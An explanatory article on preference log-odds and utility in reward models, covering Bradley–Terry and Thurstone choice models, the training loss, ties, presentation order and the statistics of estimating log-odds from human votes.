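# Preference log-odds and utility in the comparison of reward models with human judgements

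## What preference log-odds are

Preference log-odds measure how reliably a judge picks one answer over another. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the judge picks the first answer to the probability that the judge picks the second. They matter in artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots partly on such comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a program fits scores to the marks. Chess ratings use the same scale in different units, and economists call the underlying model the binary logit.

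Comparisons are most useful where nobody can write down a correct answer. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on training language models from human feedback, gives an example from February 2025, when he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A rhymes in neat couplets, while Poem B is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Most readers will have a view on which is better, although no marking scheme settles it.

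### From votes to log-odds

Suppose that 100 people read the two poems and 70 of them choose A. The probability p that a reader drawn at random from this group prefers A is 0.7. The odds are p/(1 − p), here 0.7/0.3 or about 2.33, which means that A wins seven times for every three times it loses. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

preference log-odds = ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85

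The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any log-odds z back into a probability. For example, log-odds of 0.85 give a probability of about 0.7.

| Probability that A wins | Odds | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

Log-odds can be converted to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The Elo formula multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the odds by 400, so one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Poem A's lead over poem B is equivalent to a 147-point rating advantage in chess. The analogy goes back to early work on learning from human comparisons, including *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). In that study, people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better clip. The difference between two clips' predicted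 rewards estimated the chance that a person would choose one over the other, just as an Elo difference estimates the chance of a win.

### Why the logarithm, and what it hides

One reason to take the logarithm is symmetry. If the odds for A are 2.33, the odds for B are 0.43, and it is not obvious that both numbers describe the same split. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.85. Swapping the answers changes only the sign, and log-odds of zero mean that the group splits evenly.

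Log-odds can also take any value, like the difference between two scores, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. If a program added up points for clarity, tone and accuracy, any total would be valid as log-odds, but treating the totals as probabilities would eventually produce an impossible value such as 1.2.

Log-odds also allow evidence to be combined by addition. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published long after his death, based his methods on the "factor principle": the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a factor. The factor is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in their beds, compared with one in four of the rest. Turing conceded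 that these facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If a man has died in his bed, the odds of heart failure start at 1 to 4, the factor is (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, and the odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum: −1.39 + 0.98 = −0.41. A second clue would add another term, provided that it gave separate information from the first. Someone predicting which of two answers a crowd will prefer can add up evidence in the same way.

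Despite these conveniences, log-odds exaggerate small differences in probability near 0 and 1. Moving from a probability of 0.50 to 0.51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises them by 0.70, more than seventeen times as much. Among 100 readers, either change means that one person switched sides. A difference between log-odds of 3.9 and 4.6 may therefore look substantial but reflect a single vote, and when the readers are unanimous, the log-odds are infinite. In averages over many pairs of answers, a few near-unanimous pairs can outweigh a large number of close ones.

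Human carelessness also limits the log-odds seen in the data, although the scale itself has no upper limit. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* adjusts for this by assuming that raters make mistakes at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero however lopsided the comparison. If 5% of votes go to the worse answer no matter how obvious the choice, p cannot exceed 0.95 and the log-odds cannot exceed 2.94.

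Log-odds also do not measure how strongly each person prefers an answer. Seventy readers who love poem A and seventy who lean slightly towards it produce the same 0.85. Some developers do ask raters how strong their preference is. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters placed each pair on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but the developers reduced these ratings to a choice between the two answers before training. Log-odds do not show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on screen, and sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

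### Reward models, judge models and policies

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers train models to stand in for people. A reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that converts a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. A judge model is an ordinary language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The policy is the model that developers are trying to improve. In the standard method, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalises the policy for drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.

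The reward model learns from pairs in which a person has chosen one answer and rejected the other. Its margin on a pair is the score of one answer minus the score of the other. The usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln σ(margin)

where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The formula treats the margin as log-odds: σ converts it to a probability that a judge would make this choice, and the loss is large when that probability was small. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) contains the assumption in its barest form, an equation with ln[p/(1 − p)] on one side and the difference between two rewards on the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which can be derived from the idea that judges compare noisy impressions of value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning,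 describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The goldfish poems show why minimising the loss moves the margin towards the log-odds of the vote. Of the 100 comparisons, seventy favour A and thirty favour B. If the reward model gives both poems the same score, the margin is 0, the implied probability is one half, and the average loss is 0.693. With a margin of 0.85 in favour of A, the loss is 0.357 for each vote for A and 1.204 for each vote for B, which averages 0.611. Raising the margin to 2.20, an implied probability of 90%, lowers the loss on votes for A but raises it to 2.303 on each vote for B. The average rises to 0.765, which is higher than when the scores were equal. The average loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.7. A real reward model is trained on many prompts, often with a single vote on each, and has to generalise, so its margin for any particular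 pair is not guaranteed to match this value.

The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 3.10 and 2.25 imply the same probability as 103.10 and 102.25. Zhao concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a tax explanation does not show that the poem is better, because the two were never compared in the training data.

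### Three quantities with one name

Writers on language models use "preference log-odds", or close variants of the term, for at least three different numbers, which can have different values for the same pair of poems.

The most concrete preference log-odds are calculated from how often people prefer answer A to answer B. If A gets 70 votes out of 100, the log-odds are ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This figure describes those readers on the day they were asked, under the instructions they had. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts such labels with the answer key of a mathematical dataset, because two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward length because it looks helpful, or confidence in a wrong answer. The vote share also combines people whose preferences may differ. In the set-up of *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*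 (2026), every annotator has a private utility for each answer, but the reward model learns only from the pooled share of votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the fitted score also depends on whose comparisons developers sample and how they fit them.

Models can predict how often people will choose A over B. If a reward model scores A at 3.1 and B at 1.7, its margin is 1.4 and it predicts that 80% of people will choose A. The probability that a judge model names A as the better poem can also be read as a prediction. Either prediction can be wrong, and can be checked by asking people. The frequency observed in a poor sample may be inaccurate, but it is still a measurement of what the models predict.

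The last of the three concerns how likely a language model is to write each text, and involves no judgement of which is better. Given the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible text, including poems A and B. The logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities has the form of log-odds, where p is the probability that the model writes A, given that it writes one of the two. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this way. The paper studies methods for pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept, and its example is a prompt for a short restaurant review. The preference log-odds compare the probability of a review that praises the food and service with the probability of one that condemns them.

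Suppose a language model is three times as likely to write poem B as poem A. Its log-odds for A are then −1.10, while the readers' are 0.85 and the reward model's are 1.4. These values are consistent, because a model can be likely to write something that people dislike. Length can also change the language model's log-odds, even when readers' preferences stay the same. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments from which models build text. If each token had a probability of one half, ten extra tokens would make a poem about a thousand times less likely and shift the log-odds by 6.9.

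Training can tie a model's probabilities of writing each response to human choices. Zhao describes direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The relevant figure in this method is the policy's log-odds minus the reference model's, which removes the model's initial leaning. The formulas for reward models, judges and policies differ, so a reported value means little unless one knows which of them produced it.

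### Two meanings of utility

"Utility" causes a similar confusion. In its older sense, it is a number measuring how much somebody values an outcome. Lambert traces the idea from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which weighed outcomes by their probability, to the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and a rational chooser maximises its expected value. Lambert thinks that human preferences in this setting satisfy essentially none of the axioms. Models of choice also use such a number but don't require perfectly consistent preferences. The utility of an answer is called latent because researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from how often people choose the answer.

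The chooser can also be a language model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies models' choices among tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000. It fits a utility score to each task by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the models' observed choices most probable. "Utility" has its older sense here, so a task with high utility is one that the model tends to pick.

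Xu and colleagues use "utility" differently, to mean competence at the task, whatever the content. A text has high utility if it is coherent, relevant to the prompt and in the requested format. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, a glowing review and a scathing one both have high utility as long as they are readable. A jumble of food words and stray symbols has low utility, and so does a well-made Python script, because neither is a review. They also express utility on a log scale, as the log-odds that the model gives a valid answer. "Task-utility log-odds" is a less ambiguous name for this quantity than "utility".

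When utility means latent value, each answer has its own utility, and in the Bradley–Terry model the preference log-odds are the difference between the two answers' utilities. When utility means valid performance, Xu and colleagues assume that the two contrasted answers have the same utility, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other.

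## How models of choice turn utilities into log-odds

The Bradley–Terry equation, in which log-odds equal a difference between utilities, follows from a simple account of how a judge compares two answers. Each answer has a fixed utility. The judge perceives it with an error that changes from one occasion to the next, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. In symbols, the judge picks A when

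u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B

where u is an answer's utility and ε is the error, or noise. Economists call a theory of this form a random utility model. Rearranging the inequality shows that A wins whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. The chance of that depends on the gap between the utilities and on how the difference between the two errors varies, so each assumption about the noise produces its own model of choice.

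### Thurstone's noisy judge

The idea dates from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens many times does not always give the same verdict, and he concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. The most common impression fixes the specimen's place on the scale. The standard deviation of the fluctuations is its "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous specimen.

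Thurstone gave the fluctuations a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. His law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values (the utilities), σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and x₁₂ is the observed share of wins converted to standard deviations of a bell curve. A share of 70% converts to 0.52, and 80% to 0.84. The correlation r allows the two errors to move together. A judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which makes r positive. If a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, r is negative.

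The full law has more unknowns than any set of comparisons can determine, so Thurstone described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, every specimen has the same dispersion and the errors are independent. He recommended it for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV, which lets the dispersions differ moderately, to be the most useful. Reward models nevertheless assume equal noise for every answer, as in Case V, but with a different noise distribution.

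The law needs no physical measurement of the things compared, so it works for poems as well as for weights. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the law has no outside standard of correctness, so its proportions are not proportions of correct judgements. He also extended it from one person's repeated judgements to a group in which each person judges once, provided that prejudices do not split the group "in some curious way".

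Under Case V, log-odds are only roughly proportional to the utility gap. They are 1.62 times x₁₂ when the preference probability is 70%, and 1.98 times x₁₂ when it is 99%. Exact proportionality requires a different noise distribution.

### From Gumbel noise to Bradley–Terry

The Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, is a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below a value x is exp(−e^(−x)). If the two answers' noise terms independently follow this distribution, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the log-odds equal the utility gap exactly. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that treats the comparison as a race.

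The proof uses random waiting times of the kind that describe radioactive decay. If T is such a waiting time, with an average of one minute, then −ln T has the Gumbel distribution. The judge's rule therefore becomes: pick A when

u_A − ln T_A > u_B − ln T_B

Taking exponentials of both sides and turning the fractions over gives

T_A / e^(u_A) < T_B / e^(u_B)

Dividing a waiting time by e^u makes it shorter, so an answer with higher utility tends to finish sooner. The judge behaves as if each answer had an alarm clock set to go off at a random moment, with clock A ringing at an average rate of e^(u_A) per minute, and picked the answer whose clock rang first. The probability that A rings first is its share of the combined rate:

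p = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

The odds p/(1 − p) are then e^(u_A) divided by e^(u_B), and taking the logarithm gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = u_A − u_B

If poem A has a utility of 0.85 and poem B a utility of 0, their clocks ring at rates of about 2.3 and 1, and A wins 70% of the time.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 without reference to Gumbel noise. They gave each item a positive "worth" π, equivalent to e^u, and set the probability that A wins at π_A/(π_A + π_B). Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes this as a heuristic extension of the ordinary statistics of two-way choices. His interest came from taste tests, where comparing a few samples at a time limits sensory fatigue. He credits Ernst Zermelo with what seems to be the first version, published in 1929 for chess tournaments.

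A good fit to paired comparisons does not show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott found other distributions, none of them appealing, whose differences are also logistic, so they predict the same results for every pair. The Gumbel is the only independent, identically distributed noise that matches the formula for choices among three items as well as pairs. Yellott expected choices among three items to identify any noise distribution in this way, but a later note of his contains a counterexample.

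### A route without noise

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a condition on the choices themselves. His choice axiom requires the odds of picking A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available. If readers favour poem A over poem B by 7 to 3, that ratio must stay the same when a third poem is added, even though it takes votes from both. Luce proved that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when each item has a positive number v, and the probability of choosing an item is its v divided by the sum of v over all the items on offer. For two items this is the Bradley–Terry model, with ln v as the utility.

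Luce's axiom is less convincing when some options are near copies. Suppose that the list contains poem B, with weight 3, and two identical copies of poem A, each with weight 7. The axiom predicts that readers will choose one of the copies of A 82% of the time, up from 70% with a single copy, although nobody has a new reason to like the poem. Yellott showed that, for models with independent, identically distributed noise, the axiom follows from a milder condition. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each, the chance that they take coffee should not change. Among these models, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. Because the condition duplicates every option equally, it does not justify the prediction about the copied poem.

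The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical method. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In his version, utility depends on measurable attributes such as cost, and people's tastes vary, so a change in cost leads some people to switch options. The randomness comes from differences between people, whereas in Thurstone's account it comes from fluctuations within one person. Both accounts can produce the same vote share, which matters when people disagree systematically. According to the Nobel Prize's biographical page *Daniel L. McFadden*, his method helped predict how many people would use public transport. A reward model has the same structure, except that a neural network replaces the short list of attributes. In the lecture *Human Preference Models*, Truong recommends such generic models when the context of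 the choice keeps changing.

### Testing whether log-odds add up

If log-odds are differences between utilities, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus the log-odds for B over C, because u_B cancels. This prediction can fail, so checking it tests the model.

Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.70 and B beats C with probability 0.80. The log-odds are 0.85 and 1.39, and their sum of 2.23 corresponds to a probability of 0.903 that A beats C. Thurstone's Case V instead adds utility differences measured in standard deviations. The sum is 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.366, which gives a probability of 0.914. Exponentially distributed noise, which Yellott also considers, gives a probability of 1 − 2(0.3)(0.2) = 0.880.

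| Noise in each utility | Distribution of the difference | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance (Thurstone, Case V) | Normal | 0.914 |
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | Logistic | 0.903 |
| Exponential | Laplace | 0.880 |

Few experiments could distinguish between the first two rows. Even if the probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 were known exactly, the difference between 0.914 and 0.903 would reach two standard errors only after about 2,800 comparisons of A with C. Yellott reports that all three models fit a large body of real comparisons very well.

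The models' predictions differ sharply for lopsided pairs. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons, while Case V predicts about once in 600,000. Hardly anyone collects enough votes to check which prediction is right. Very large log-odds obtained by adding smaller steps therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

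Bradley tested additivity with data on four variants of a food product. Tasters preferred variant 2 to variant 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and variant 3 to variant 1 in 39 of 54. The log-odds are 1.00 and 0.96, so if log-odds add, variant 2 should beat variant 1 about 88% of the time. It won 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Log-odds from a few dozen votes are imprecise, so this gap alone does not show that additivity fails. When Bradley fitted one worth to each variant from all the comparisons, the model predicted 116 wins against the 112 observed. His overall test of fit gave a chi-square of 2.02 with two degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a larger value more than a third of the time. The data give no reason to reject additivity, although the sample is too small to detect a modest violation.

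In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits. When it does not, he often finds that one item has a characteristic the others lack, and that characteristic may sway judges whenever the item appears. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways than four recipes for one product, so his experience offers only mild reassurance about reward models.

### When preferences run in a circle

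A judge with a reasonable rule can produce preferences that no set of utilities could explain. Suppose that answer A is short and contains two small errors, B is longer and contains one, and C is longest and contains none. The judge overlooks a difference of one error and picks the shorter answer, but notices a difference of two and picks the answer with fewer errors. The judge therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

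If each of these preferences holds 70% of the time, the three log-odds are all 0.85, and they sum to 2.54. Differences between utilities must sum to zero around a cycle, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three answers the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair. Changing the shape of the noise does not help, because any model in which a larger utility gap means a higher chance of winning would need A to have a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible.

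A single scale can also fail even when preferences don't form a circle. If A beats B with probability 0.70 and B beats C with probability 0.80, every model with one utility per answer and the same noise for every comparison implies that A beats C more than 80% of the time. A result of 60% would rule out all of these models, even though it is consistent with the ranking A, B, C. It would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. But it would violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two win rates.

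The most permissive alternative gives every pair its own probability. Bradley uses this model as the baseline in his test of fit because it matches any table of results perfectly. It has six free parameters for four items, where Bradley–Terry has three, and 4,950 for a hundred items, where Bradley–Terry has 99. It predicts nothing about pairs that nobody has compared.

A more economical model gives each answer a few extra coordinates and allows them to interact:

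log-odds for A over B = u_A − u_B + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Here (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the extra coordinates of A and B. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds, as it should. If three answers have equal utilities and their coordinates are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. The drawback is that no single score determines which answer wins. A developer who wants the "best" answer has to specify which rivals it should beat, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks every answer to a prompt.

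### What choices cannot reveal

Even when a single scale fits, choices do not determine its zero point or unit. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model's scores, because only differences affect the probabilities. For the same reason, a mood that raises the judge's opinion of both answers equally does not affect the choice. Thurstone fixed the zero point and unit by setting one specimen's value to zero and using its dispersion as the unit.

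The missing zero point is harmless when a judge compares two answers to one prompt, but it can matter when a program learns a reward for each step of a task. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a program that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points per step leaves the predicted preference between any two clips of equal length unchanged. But each step now earns a point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever.

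The unit is missing because doubling the utilities has the same effect as halving the noise. If s is the scale of the Gumbel noise, then

log-odds = (u_A − u_B)/s

A utility gap of 0.85 with scale s = 1 and a gap of 1.70 with s = 2 both give A a 70% chance of winning. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets s to 1, which expresses utility in units of noise. Knox and colleagues point out that this choice matters when the loss for learning a reward contains other terms. It also matters when developers balance a reward model's scores against the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since doubling the scores halves the penalty's relative weight.

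### Can log-odds still measure intensity?

Log-odds measure the strength of a preference relative to noise. They may also indicate how much better one answer seems to the judge, because people confuse things that seem nearly equal but rarely those that seem far apart. Thurstone built his scale on this premise and proposed using it to measure opinions on public disputes. If the noise is the same for every pair, a log-odds value of 1.70 represents twice the utility gap that 0.85 does, whatever the unit of utility.

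On this view noise is a source of information, as an example from Knox and colleagues shows. A program can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. A perfectly consistent judge who compares the outcomes will rank the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, so the ranking does not reveal whether the program should gamble. With an inconsistent judge, how often the judge reversed a ranking would show the relative sizes of the gaps in value between the outcomes.

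The weak point is the assumption that every comparison is equally noisy. If 99 readers in 100 pick a clean copy of the goldfish poem over one with a misspelled word, the log-odds are 4.60. The mistake is easy to see, but few readers would much mind it. A patient given two conflicting pieces of medical advice may care enormously which is right but have no idea how to tell, in which case the log-odds are zero.

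Under Thurstone's law, the same difference in scale value can produce different log-odds. Suppose the answers in each of two pairs differ by 1 in scale value, and all errors are independent. If both answers in the first pair have a dispersion of 1, the better answer wins 76% of the time, with log-odds of 1.15. If both answers in the second pair have a dispersion of 2, the better answer wins 64% of the time, with log-odds of 0.57. Researchers who want to read log-odds as intensity of preference can estimate the dispersions, and Thurstone showed that five items are enough if every pair has the same correlation. But his solution measures everything against the dispersion of one chosen item, so it provides no common unit for different judges or topics.

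Truong raises the more basic doubt that many choices are intuitive and do not maximise any utility, and that choices vary with the wording of the question and the chooser's emotional state. His partial answer is that a model can, in principle, always include more of the context.

When judges compare similar answers to one prompt under the same conditions, larger log-odds are reasonable evidence that they perceive a larger gap between the answers. Log-odds are poor evidence of this across prompts or groups of judges, because the noise may differ as much as the utilities do. Measuring how much people care requires another kind of question, such as what they would give up to get the better answer or which gambles they would accept.

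### Ties and the order of presentation

The models so far assume that the judge always chooses one of the two items. Thurstone doubted that judges reliably detect very small differences, and many raters will call a pair equal if given the option. Bradley describes two ways to extend the Bradley–Terry model to include ties.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds a threshold, η. The judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds η in either direction, and otherwise declares a tie. The probability that A wins is therefore σ(u_A − u_B − η), where σ is the logistic function. Davidson's 1970 model weights a win for each answer by that answer's worth, π_A or π_B, and a tie by ν√(π_Aπ_B), where ν controls how common ties are. The probability of each result is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. In both models, ties are most common when the answers have equal utility.

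Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model treat ties differently. Suppose the utility gap is 0.85 and 28.5% of votes are ties. Davidson's model predicts 50% wins for A and 21.5% for B. Leaving out the ties gives log-odds of 0.85, the true gap, because the tie weight does not affect the ratio of wins. Rao and Kupper's model predicts 54% and 18%, and leaving out the ties gives log-odds of 1.12. Under their model, a study that discards ties therefore overstates the preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer understates it in this example, giving 0.76 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.59 under Davidson's. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in applications and treats the choice between them as a matter of intuitive appeal. Even so, published log-odds are hard to compare unless each paper states how it counted ties.

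The order of the answers can also bias a comparison. In one model that Bradley discusses, the answer shown first gains a constant c in log-odds. If the researcher shows each order equally often and adds up the votes, some bias remains. With a utility gap of 0.85 in A's favour and c = 1, A wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. The average is 66%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.68. Calculating the log-odds separately for each order and then averaging them recovers 0.85.

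### Summed reward or regret

All these models take a utility for each option as given. When the options are clips of behaviour, researchers also have to decide how utility depends on what happens in the clip. The usual assumption, including in the 2017 study of clips of a program's behaviour, is that it is the sum of the rewards collected. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Where chance plays no part,

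regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

and the log-odds for clip A over clip B are B's regret minus A's. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in another. The first car has not yet lost any points, so summed reward favours it. Regret favours the second, because the first car is about to crash.

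To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid, gaining or losing money on the way, and then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. After removing participants who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted a scale factor for each model, so that a poor choice of unit would not worsen its predictions, and measured the average loss on preferences not used in the fitting. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted better, but the typical probability it gave to the choice a person made was only about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. The evidence also comes from a single game whose payoffs the participants had studied.

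The summed-reward and regret models make the same predictions when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end, and chance doesn't affect what happens. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so the two models make the same predictions for the goldfish poems. Their predictions could differ for a reply in the middle of a conversation, where a judge may prefer a clarifying question because it makes a better answer possible.

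## Estimating log-odds from human comparisons

Researchers never see the probability p in the log-odds formula. They see votes and have to estimate p from them. Suppose that 20 readers compare the two goldfish poems and 14 choose A. The obvious estimate puts the share of votes in place of p:

ln(wins/losses) = ln(14/6) = 0.85

Statisticians call this the empirical log-odds. It equals the figure for 70 votes out of 100, but 20 votes leave much more room for error. The standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value, is approximately

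√(1/wins + 1/losses) = √(1/14 + 1/6) = 0.49

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.11 to 1.80 in log-odds, or 47% to 86% in probability. The interval includes an even split, so 14 votes out of 20 do not establish that readers prefer A.

The formula follows from the variance of the vote share, which is p(1 − p)/n for n votes. A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, so multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives the variance of the log-odds, 1/[np(1 − p)]. To reach a standard error of 0.1 when p is 0.7, a researcher needs 1/(0.01 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 476 votes. The same precision requires 400 votes for an even split, about 1,100 for a 90% preference, and about 10,100 for a 99% preference. The vote share, by contrast, varies least when the result is lopsided.

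This assumes that the votes are independent. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, perhaps because all the readers attend the same poetry class, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 476 votes give about as much precision as 19 independent ones.

### Unanimous votes

If five readers compare the poems and all choose A, the estimate is ln(5/0), which is infinite. This is common with small panels. When p is 0.7, five readers agree unanimously about one time in six. The usual remedy adds half a vote to each side:

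ln[(wins + ½)/(losses + ½)] = ln(5.5/0.5) = 2.40

Putting the same adjusted counts into the standard error gives 1.48, and an interval from 38% to 99.5%. Five unanimous votes are weak evidence.

The half vote also corrects a bias. Because log-odds change faster as vote shares become more lopsided, the raw estimate is too far from zero on average, by roughly (2p − 1)/[2np(1 − p)], or 0.05 for 20 votes at p = 0.7. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* explains that adding half a vote to each side cancels this leading term of the bias. The correction lowers the estimate for 14 votes out of 20 from 0.85 to 0.80. With only five votes at p = 0.7, the corrected estimates average 0.82, close to the true 0.85.

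However, the correction introduces its own bias when preferences are strong and votes are few. If p is 0.99, the true log-odds are 4.60, but five votes can never produce an estimate above 2.40, and the average estimate is 2.33. The estimates are finite and stable, but they understate near-unanimous preferences, so a study that collects five votes per pair will make the clearest cases look much like moderately clear ones.

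According to *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*, correlation between votes adds a bias to the estimated log-odds that does not shrink as votes accumulate, and the half-vote correction does not remove it either. With ρ = 0.05 and p = 0.7, the bias is about 0.05, which is small compared with the loss of precision.

### Fitting many items at once

With a third poem, C, a researcher could estimate each pair's log-odds separately, but the three estimates would rarely add up. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds one utility per poem that best explains all the votes together. If w_ij is the number of times item i beats item j, the quantity to maximise is

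log-likelihood = Σ w_ij ln σ(u_i − u_j)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed votes. With the sign reversed, it is also the reward-model training loss, added up over the votes.

Suppose readers compare each pair of poems 20 times. A beats B by 14 to 6, B beats C by 16 to 4, and A beats C by 17 to 3, so A wins 31 comparisons, B wins 22 and C wins 7. At the best fit, each poem's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Zermelo's method finds this fit by repeatedly multiplying each poem's worth, e^u, by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins.

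If the three worths start at 1, the model predicts 20 wins for each poem. A actually won 31, so its worth becomes 31/20 = 1.55. B's becomes 1.10 and C's becomes 0.35. These worths give A a 58% chance against B and an 82% chance against C, for a total of 28.0 predicted wins. This is still below 31, so A's worth rises again.

| Steps taken | Predicted wins (A, B, C) | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
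| 0 | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.0, 23.5, 8.5 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 29.6, 23.1, 7.2 | 1.78 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30.3, 22.6, 7.1 | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| About 12 | 31.0, 22.0, 7.0 | 1.96 | 1.23 |

The utilities in the table are relative to C, whose utility is set to zero. The fitted log-odds for A over C are 1.96. This is between the 1.73 given by the 20 direct votes alone and the 2.23 given by adding the log-odds for A over B (0.85) and B over C (1.39). The fitted model predicts 13.5 wins for A over B, 15.5 for B over C and 17.5 for A over C, each half a win from the actual result.

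The indirect evidence from votes involving C also reduces the standard error for A against B from 0.49 to 0.42. This gain in precision depends on additivity. If C appeals to readers for some unrelated reason, its votes bias the estimate for A against B while still narrowing the interval.

### When the scores are not determined

Some sets of votes have no single, finite best fit. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, raising its utility would always increase the likelihood, so the estimate would be infinite. If readers compared A only with B, and C only with a fourth poem D, the votes would not determine the gap in utility between the two pairs. Yamasaki (2026) notes in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that neither problem arises if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

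Data can meet the condition and still link some models only weakly. An arena is a website where people vote between models. When it retires models, it stops collecting votes that might connect the remaining ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, had withdrawn many models without telling their developers, and argues that this made its rankings less reliable.

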